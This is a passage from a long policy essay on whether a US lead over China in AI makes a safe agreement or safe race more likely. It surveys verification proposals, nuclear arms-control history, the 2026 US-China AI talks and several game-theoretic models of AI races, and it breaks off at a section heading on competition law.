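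In *America First Meets Safety First*, the policy researchers Brundage and Werner (2025) expect the American lead to lose value. They argue that China lacks chips rather than skilled engineers, and that extra compute brings diminishing returns. Export controls have slowed China down, but in their view only delay its development of very powerful AI. They want the United States to both compete and cooperate, and to reach an agreement before Beijing mobilises its industry for AI. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the party's rule, they could probably build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Their argument favours negotiating early, whatever the size of the gap.

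A wide lead also makes cheating less dangerous for the leader. Suppose the two countries agree to develop AI at a fraction *v* of normal speed, and the follower secretly works at *s* times normal speed. It closes a lead of *L* months in *L*/(*s* − *v*) months. If the agreed pace is half speed and the follower works at normal speed, a six-month lead lasts a year, while a one-month lead lasts only two months. Inspectors who took six months to discover the violation would find it six months before the follower caught up in the first case, but four months after in the second.

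A wide lead gives little protection against cheating if the country that cheats has automated its AI research, because even a two-year lead could then disappear within months. An agreement signed before research is automated would be easier to enforce than one signed afterward.

As the US lead widens, the United States has less need to trust China to keep an agreement. China has more need to trust the United States, because if the United States cheated, China would start behind and fall further behind. China would then want closer inspection of American laboratories, but the United States would have more reason to refuse because those laboratories hold the secrets most worth stealing. Near parity, the two countries share the risk of cheating more evenly, but neither has long to react.

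### How each side could check the other

Goldstein and Salib think the US and Chinese governments could monitor the most important AI projects, because the most powerful systems will need huge, conspicuous industrial sites. They think this holds despite DeepSeek's success with modest computing power. If a small cluster of chips can produce a good model, a large cluster can produce a much better one, so a country hiding a small project would not have the best AI. The governments would need to know about only the best models.

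Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory run by an American and a Chinese chief executive, with the two governments sharing control and tax revenue equally. Both countries would receive its models at the same time, so neither would gain a sudden advantage. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, or each side would worry about a better project elsewhere. It would also have to survive political crises. Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty with detailed inspection arrangements, as evidence that rivals can be open with each other. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine.

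Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to verify an agreement by tracking the use of compute. They base this on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their methods worked. In an AI version, engineers from each country might test monitoring equipment at one data centre in the other. They would have to show that they could distinguish training a new model from serving customers, without learning commercial or military secrets.

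Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's policy paper, warns that chip controls may lose the United States the cooperation it would need from China to verify limits through chips. China would have to declare its chips and let outsiders monitor them. Export controls give it a reason to distrust American hardware and to rely on chips that Americans know less about. They have also created a smuggling trade, and a Chinese company that trained its models on smuggled chips could not give an honest inventory without exposing its suppliers.

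Export controls have one advantage for verification. As long as China makes few advanced chips, foreign analysts can estimate its total supply from a small number of factories and the licences that Washington grants. If Ding is right that the controls encourage China to build a large chip industry, its supply will become much harder to estimate over time.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the most ambitious recent plan. Axios' *First look* describes it as a proposed deal among all the major powers to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", during which several companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained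 model, which would let outsiders check the companies' safety work.

So much openness would probably narrow the gap, because followers could read about the leader's methods. The United States would keep its models and chips but lose much of its research advantage. That might answer China's objection to staying in second place. But anyone cheating with a hidden data centre could use the published methods at full speed. The agreement would also have to last about 14 years, under several American presidents. Kokotajlo expects that governments may not listen, but thinks the group should recommend what would actually be good.

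### Nuclear agreements at different gaps

The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence for both views. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with uranium mines. Under the plan, inspectors could enter every country, and no government could veto punishment for violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

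The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect because it needed Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Goldstein and Salib's theory fits the case well, because the plan required the follower to stop trying to catch up while the leader still had its weapons and would always know how to build them.

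The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, in May 1972, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based missile launchers to the Americans' 1,054, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. One part of the agreement limited defences against missiles. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, and both countries went on to add thousands of them. Even at rough parity, the United States avoided limits on a technology in which it was ahead.

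Earlier agreements show that parity is not essential. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, when the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In a 1922 naval treaty, Japan agreed to limit the tonnage of its largest warships to 60% of what the United States and Britain were each allowed. In return, it got something it valued, an American and British promise not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

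| Proposal | Balance at the time | Main means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Japan well behind the US and Britain | Large warships were hard to hide | Signed, lapsed in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only the US had atomic bombs | Inspectors in every country | Soviet Union refused |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | US far ahead in warheads | Instruments that detected tests from a distance | Signed |
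| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity | Satellites | Signed |

The ease of checking explains these results at least as well as the size of the gap does. The only proposal in the table that failed would have required Stalin to admit foreign inspectors throughout the Soviet Union. In 1972, satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had without anyone's permission. This is discouraging for AI, because satellite images cannot show what is running in a data centre.

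Much else changed between 1946 and 1972. The Baruch Plan would have placed a whole industry under international control, while SALT I froze some kinds of weapons for a few years. By 1946 Soviet spies had obtained details of the American bomb, so Stalin had good reason to expect to catch up. By 1972 each country could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, and both governments had been through the Cuban missile crisis. With so few cases and so many differences, nobody can tell how much the narrower gap contributed to the agreement.

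The gap in AI could also double or disappear before negotiators finished a treaty designed around it. The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years, about five times as long as the present American lead in AI models.

### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. The Biden administration had held an earlier round with China in Geneva in 2024. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials believed the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress, risks and weaknesses. The country ahead in AI could want talks for that reason even if it did not intend to accept limits.

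The attack on Hugging Face and the release of Kimi K3, both in July, made AI a more urgent subject. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by a Washington think tank on 10 September, advised the two countries to explore pacing frontier AI in their next round of talks. Four days later, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting.

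Officials held their first dialogue on AI shortly before that meeting, as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that he and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents. He wanted both sides to reach a common understanding of the main dangers, including agents that escape control and groups that answer to no government. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* also quotes him as blaming OpenAI's managers for the Hugging Face attack and saying that AI laboratories could slow down at any time.

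Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements differed slightly in wording (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and promised another exchange "by November". China's State Council kept the term "AI" and promised it "in November".

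The agreement did not limit either country's AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

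The attack on Hugging Face seems to explain the agreement better than a narrower gap does. The attack gave both governments a reason to talk whatever the gap was, and the hotline deals with accidents like it. Supporters of the narrow-gap view could point out that the agreement came two months after Kimi K3 appeared to shrink the American lead, but it also came two months after the attack.

Chinese officials had more specific plans for November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an outlet linked to Chinese state television, says that negotiators ran out of time in September and left the details for the next round. It proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would matter most for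 verification, because without them a government could safely keep quiet about an embarrassing accident.

Trump publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at the beginning of October, a week after Xi's visit. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also announced a voluntary accord on AI with six American technology companies. His position fits Goldstein and Salib's prediction that a country in the lead sees little to gain from an agreement. But it is not strong evidence for that prediction, because he also opposes strict regulation of American companies at home and might have refused even if China had been level with the US.

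By November the administration was more willing to talk. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Two days before the meeting, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

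On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met three days later and discussed AI safety. Goldstein and Salib had proposed easing such restrictions in exchange for cooperation on safety, but the United States did not publicly offer this. The meeting is mild evidence that China will discuss AI risks even under pressure, though it would give up much more by accepting limits than by discussing them.

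The Shenzhen meeting produced two statements of principle. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him applying this to "any military decisions" at one point and to major military operations at another. A rule limited to major operations might allow a drone to choose its own targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

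The military agreement extends Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This kind of limit is the easiest to accept, whatever the size of the gap, because neither country has to slow its AI development and neither has offered to let the other check compliance.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government is known to have announced a separate session or any results from one. A caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the session as due that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

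## What mathematical models of AI races say about the size of the gap

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study how the two sides in a race would respond to each other. They specify each side's choices and payoffs, then look for an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own choices. These models can show which assumptions make a wide gap look safe or dangerous, but they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do. Most measure the gap in abstract units of capability, so their results can be used to compare wide gaps with narrow ones but cannot be converted into months of lead.

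### Caution that costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a race between teams of fixed capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1 it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

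Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower overtakes if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

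The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.4, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.1. The follower would accept the resulting 90% chance of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With no gap and any enmity, both teams choose no safety, since each can win by being slightly less careful than the other.

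A wider gap makes this race safer until the gap equals the enmity, at which point the leader is as careful as it can be. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the gap.

The result depends on the follower having few options. In the model, the follower can influence the leader only by threatening to finish first, and it never builds a dangerous system of its own after losing. The leader can use its lead only for safety.

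Jeffrey Ding cited this model against a large American lead. The passage he quotes is about the number of teams, and the paper does find that extra teams can increase the danger. But when everyone knows every team's capability, extra teams increase the danger by narrowing the gap between the best two. If each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). Going from two teams to five cuts that gap from a third to a sixth, which at an enmity of 1 halves the winner's average safety level. The passage is a good argument for having fewer competitors, but the model supports a larger lead.

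### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption that caution slows a country down, but give each country only two choices, to race or to pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A country that pauses removes this risk and moves more slowly, but it can still finish first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a pause can be in a country's own interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

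If both countries make the same choice, a leader with an advantage of Δ wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. With Δ at 0.3 and σ at 0.1, the leader wins 95.3% of the time. A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, and its chance rises from *P* to

*P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*) × exp(−*B*)), with *B* = 0.15/σ.

Here *B* is 1.5. Racing while the other country does not would raise the leader's chance of winning to 98.9% and the follower's from 4.7% to 18.2%. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a loss of control is worth −*C* to both countries.

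If the follower pauses, the leader gets 0.953 by pausing too and at most 0.989 × 0.85 = 0.84 by racing, even if losing control does no harm. The leader is already so likely to win that the extra speed is not worth the risk. If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.047 by pausing and 0.155 − 0.027*C* by racing. It therefore races unless *C* is above about 3.9, meaning it thinks losing control would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The leader prefers to pause even when it expects the follower to race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, "subversion".

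The table shows the equilibrium chance of losing control for four sizes of lead, calculated from their formulas. Where it shows two figures, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
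| 3 | 0% or 15% | 0% or 15% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0% or 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the wider argument about the American lead appears in the row for a cost of 3, where a lead of 0.3 is far safer than a race between equals but less safe than a pause that equals agree on and keep. People who accept every number in that row could still disagree about whether to widen the lead, because some trust diplomacy and others don't.

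A lead makes the leader more willing to join a mutual pause and the follower less willing. At parity, either country is willing once *C* is above 1.6. With a lead of 0.3, the leader is willing at any value of *C*, but the follower's threshold rises to 3.9. A smaller prize would lower the follower's threshold, to about 2.5 if the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the winner's payoff. Doubling σ, which makes the outcome of the race less certain, would lower it to 1.9.

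As in the older model, the game ends when one country wins, and the loser never builds a second, riskier system. Roussel and colleagues say later work should relax this assumption, among others. The countries also choose only once, so the leader cannot change its choice after seeing the follower race.

### A follower close enough to gamble

The follower in that model gets a fixed boost from racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, looks more closely at what a follower could achieve by cutting corners. Two countries each have a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In every period, a country can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. Deploying the most powerful version it can build, rather than a weaker one, raises both its chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster. A country at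 level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e* and a disaster is worth −1 to both countries, with *e* always below 1.

A follower might gamble if it is sure to lose by waiting. Suppose deploying now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If deploying neither succeeds nor causes a disaster, the follower loses, as it would have by waiting. Its expected payoffs depend on enmity and on the chance of success.

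| Enmity | Chance that the attempt wins | Wait | Deploy now | Better for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.20 | −0.24 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 20% | −0.60 | −0.52 | Deploy now |
| 0.6 | 2% | −0.60 | −0.63 | Wait |

The follower gambles only if it is both hostile and reasonably capable. It doesn't gamble when its enmity is 0.2, because losing is tolerable, or when its chance of winning is 2%, because it has too little to gain.

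A hostile and capable follower can become safer if it catches up. Greater knowledge lets it deploy a system as powerful as before without going to the limit of what it understands, perhaps with a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%. It also has less reason to hurry because it has a fair chance of winning later. In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find that a tie is safer than a gap when enmity is high and the follower's cruder technology is highly effective. When both enmity and effectiveness are moderate, the gap is safer, because a follower that had held back starts to compete once it draws level. The risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that cutting corners would hardly help it.

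This agrees with the suspicion that a medium-sized gap is the most dangerous, but the danger here comes from deployment rather than preventive war. The follower deploys a system it does not understand because that is its only chance of winning. The leader may respond by taking more risks itself, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

Whether China is now in the dangerous range depends on what a system a few months behind the frontier could achieve. In ordinary commerce and espionage, a country that carelessly deployed a slightly weaker model would probably not gain a decisive advantage. It might gain one during recursive self-improvement, if it handed its research over to barely tested AI systems and overtook a leader that was still checking its own.

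The draft also shows that sharing safety methods can increase the danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither the leader nor the follower deploys its most powerful technology while doing so carries a risk above about 20%. Once research has brought that risk below about 17%, both deploy at once, and the total chance of a disaster rises. Larger safety improvements do lower the total risk. Lower enmity never raises it, so Stafford and colleagues would often rather make rivals less hostile than adjust the gap between them.

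The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it compares a tie with just one size of gap and cannot show where a gap becomes too wide or too narrow. Its results also describe the least risky of the possible equilibria, so real rivals might face more risk.

### A race in which both sides can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (stopped) to 1. Safety research raises a "safety threshold" at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the frontier, which is the capability of the more capable firm, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the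 hazard, can grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's advances, with α larger than β. A lead therefore raises profits throughout the race, whereas the earlier models have a single prize at the end.

In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing equilibrium", the follower always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, which can be zero, and then waits for safety research or the follower to catch up. The follower's racing adds no danger while the leader waits, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. Once both are at the threshold, they advance at the speed of safety research and run no risk. If safety research starts too far behind, however, the leader does not wait.

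The size of the hazard determines whether this can happen. In the simplest case the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, and there are three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Moving at full speed instead of at speed *g* makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which more than pays for the risk.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
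- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. If safety research ran at 0.9 of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because pacing then slows growth less.

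The formulas have a consequence for the size of the lead that runs against the simpler models. Take a hazard of 0.9, in the middle region, and a discount rate of 3, and let the leader start at the safety threshold with a lead of *G*. Measured against its current profits, racing forever is worth 0.345 to the leader. Letting the follower catch up and then pacing beside it is worth

0.333 + 0.067 × exp(−6*G*).

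This comes to 0.370 with a lead of 0.1, so the leader waits, and to 0.339 with a lead of 0.4, so the leader races. The leader switches from waiting to racing at a lead of about 0.29. A leader that waits gradually loses its advantage, and it gets the reward, a safe future in which both firms pace, only after the follower catches up. A wider lead makes that wait longer.

A leader at the threshold races if the hazard is low and waits if it is high, regardless of the size of its lead. The size of the lead matters only at intermediate hazard levels, where a wide lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the leader profits from staying ahead and loses something with every step the follower takes. That assumption might fit a company with customers to keep, but it would not fit a government that valued its lead only as extra time for safety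 work.

What the follower does after catching up matters as much as the lead. If the leader in this example expects the follower to keep racing once they are level, waiting with a lead of 0.1 is worth only 0.340, so the leader races from the start. Some understanding with the follower about what happens after it catches up may therefore help persuade a leader to use its lead for safety.

### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

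All this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only when they go on sale, after a delay of *L*. Profits and danger also begin only at that point. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices and starts racing too.

In the example with a hazard of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 0.400, while secretly breaking it is worth 0.372 if the delay is 0.2 and 0.410 if the delay is 1. Both firms keep their word if the delay is no longer than about 0.61. Firms can pace together at any delay when the hazard is above the upper boundary, but they can't even at a very short delay when it is below the lower boundary.

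A firm might therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, with staff inside the company, could report progress before a model reaches the market. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos showed that delays between progress and release do occur.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite about information. In their model, danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows its lead is small cuts its safety level to match. The results differ because each team in their model makes a single choice, so it can use the information only to adjust its own caution. Openness helps in a race that continues, because a team can also make its restraint conditional on the other side's. Relations between the United States and China resemble the continuing race more closely, at least until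 one of them is about to win.

### A model with the lead in months

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures the gap in calendar time. The leader starts with a six-month lead, at the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems. At full speed, it needs another 18 months to build a system that surpasses top human experts in every field, and its own development has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not an estimate. In the model, knowledge from safety research accumulates and makes every later system less dangerous.

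The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the main example, learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. The follower learns less as the gap closes, so a leader that stops completely stays ahead for 12 months, rather than the six it would have if the follower kept its initial pace. If the leader only slows down, the follower never overtakes it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. However, the length of time the leader could later stop and still stay ahead shrinks.

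In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for as long as it can and works on safety meanwhile. Gan then calculates what happens if the leader first weakens the follower.

| Change to the follower | Longest pause, in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.4 | 24% |
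| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 | 24% |
| Rate of learning from the leader halved | 15.2 | 18% |

These figures support widening the lead. They also favour better security over tighter chip controls, but the rows compare changes of different sizes. A 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in its learning each add about 0.6 months. The model also leaves out what each policy would cost and whether that policy could work.

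The figures depend even more on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes. This could happen if, for example, the winner used its system to protect the world against later ones. If the follower still finishes its own, less careful project, most of the benefit disappears. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7% under the optimistic assumption but leaves it at 79% under the pessimistic one.

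The way the leader slows down also affects the risk. Gan tests a rule that caps the risk a country may take each month. When the leader has no rival, the rule lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When a follower is racing behind it, the rule raises the world's total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader most at the end, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up.

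### Agreements between unequal countries

Gan also uses the model to study a verified pause. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. If *p* is the chance that a cheat is caught in time and both countries then race, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *p* is 32% or more. In this model, the agreement can therefore hold even if inspectors fail to catch about two-thirds of secret projects in time.

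The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause, even though the capability gap stays the same, because both countries keep adding compute that a secret project could use. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Faster detection costs more, and in the main example, after 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

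If a follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the two countries could not start an agreement. This supports the view that a wide gap makes cheating less dangerous, though much of that effect comes from a gap in compute.

Yet a stronger leader can also make the agreement less attractive to the follower. The main example assumes that each country would win a contested race half the time and hold half the control under an agreement. If the leader's share of control were 60%, the follower would gain less from keeping the agreement, and the chance of catching it cheating would have to rise from 32% to 43%. The agreement would then last 2.9 months instead of 18.9. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have this problem in mind when they argue that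 China will not accept permanent second place.

In the real world, a single advantage in chips would both give the leader more warning of cheating and leave the follower less to gain from complying. Gan varies these effects one at a time, so we can't tell from the model which would be stronger.

### Models without a gap

Some prominent models cannot be used to compare a wide lead with a narrow one, because their players are identical. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) describes a "suicide region" in which two countries deploy human-level AI even though each expects to be worse off as a result.

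Suppose two countries are racing to deploy an AI. The first to deploy it spends 10 and has a 50% chance of doing so safely, in which case it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. Otherwise, there is a disaster and both lose 200. The first country's expected payoff is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 and the other's is −100, so each would rather be first, by a margin of 40. If both lost 2,000 in a disaster instead, the expected payoffs would be −960 and −1,000, and the margin would still be 40. Both countries lose the same amount in a disaster whichever deploys first, so a larger loss does not deter either from deploying first.

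The cancellation relies on both countries being ready to deploy at the same time. If the follower were a year away, the leader could wait without the follower deploying in its place. If a year of safety work raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the leader's payoff from deploying would rise from −60 to 80 − 40 − 10 = 30. A gap could therefore remove the trap, but Tan does not model one, so the result is evidence only about neck-and-neck races.

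The paper allows countries to hold different beliefs about safety. If each thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, each sees a further benefit of 0.1 × 200 = 20 in winning the race. This benefit grows with the size of the disaster, so leaders who worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to hurry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between identical companies within one country. In the paper's formula for the effect of a head start, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. But in equilibrium all the companies choose the same speed, so the paper has no result on whether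 a wider gap is safer.

Most models treat a country as a single player, but the United States has several leading companies. In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% when three companies race, and a common limit on research speed lowers it to 6%. If only one company slows to that limit, its rivals also slow somewhat, but the chance falls only to 57%. A wider lead over China would not change these figures.

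The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September sets no limit on speed, so in this model the companies would race as fast as before. These figures depend on the assumed 75% risk. If the assumed risk is 25%, a common speed limit lowers the chance of a catastrophe to about 4%.

### What the models leave out

The follower cannot damage the leader's project in any of these models, and this omission makes wide leads look safer. In the game that Roussel and colleagues describe, a follower 0.6 behind has an expected payoff of less than 0.01 when *C* is 1, compared with 0.275 at parity. If sabotage had a one-in-five chance of restoring parity, it would be worth about 0.05 to the follower, several times its expected payoff without sabotage. The follower might well attempt it if it could hide its role. The model's estimate of almost negligible risk from a very wide lead would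 then be much too low.

The models also leave out theft, except as gradual learning in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Stealing an AI model would close much of the gap at once. If that happened after the leader had slowed down, the leader could lose a race it had planned to win safely. In the Armstrong model with an enmity of 1, a leader might be 0.3 ahead and have settled on a safety level of 0.3. If theft then cut its lead to 0.1, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, raising the chance of disaster from 70% to about 80%.

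A leader could also misjudge its lead. In all the versions described here, the players know the size of the initial gap, but nobody knows the American lead that precisely. Suppose again that the true gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. A leader that believes the gap is 0.2 is less careful than it could be, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 80%. A leader that believes the gap is 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the follower knows the true gap, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%. In this example, overestimating the lead adds twice as much risk as underestimating it by the same amount, so a careful leader would plan around a low estimate.

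## Whether the United States would spend a lead on safety

A lead gives time for safety work only if the developers who are ahead slow down. The United States is some months ahead of China, but several competing companies share that lead, and no American official sets their pace. Some formal models assume that a leader spends its whole lead on safety. The record of American companies and the US government in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how much they would spend in practice.

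### A country's lead and a company's lead

Dario Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, Amodei also wrote that these companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also close on CAISI's private programming test, though Anthropic's was well ahead at turning known flaws into attacks.

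Suppose the leading American company has American rivals one, three and five months behind it, and the best Chinese company is eight months behind. The leader can stop only until the nearest company still working at full speed catches up.

| Who slows down | Nearest company still at full speed | Months the leader can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | Second American company | 1 |
| The top two | Third American company | 3 |
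| The top three | Fourth American company | 5 |
| All four | Best Chinese company | 8 |

If the Chinese company fell back to 20 months behind, only the last row would change. By this calculation, a wider lead over China adds no time until every leading American company slows down. A single company that refuses can keep the others from using most of the lead.

A company that stops alone also does little to delay the danger. However long the leader in this example stops, the second company reaches any dangerous capability at most a month later than the leader would have. The leader has then given up its own lead, but the United States has spent hardly any of its lead over China.

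### What competition law allows

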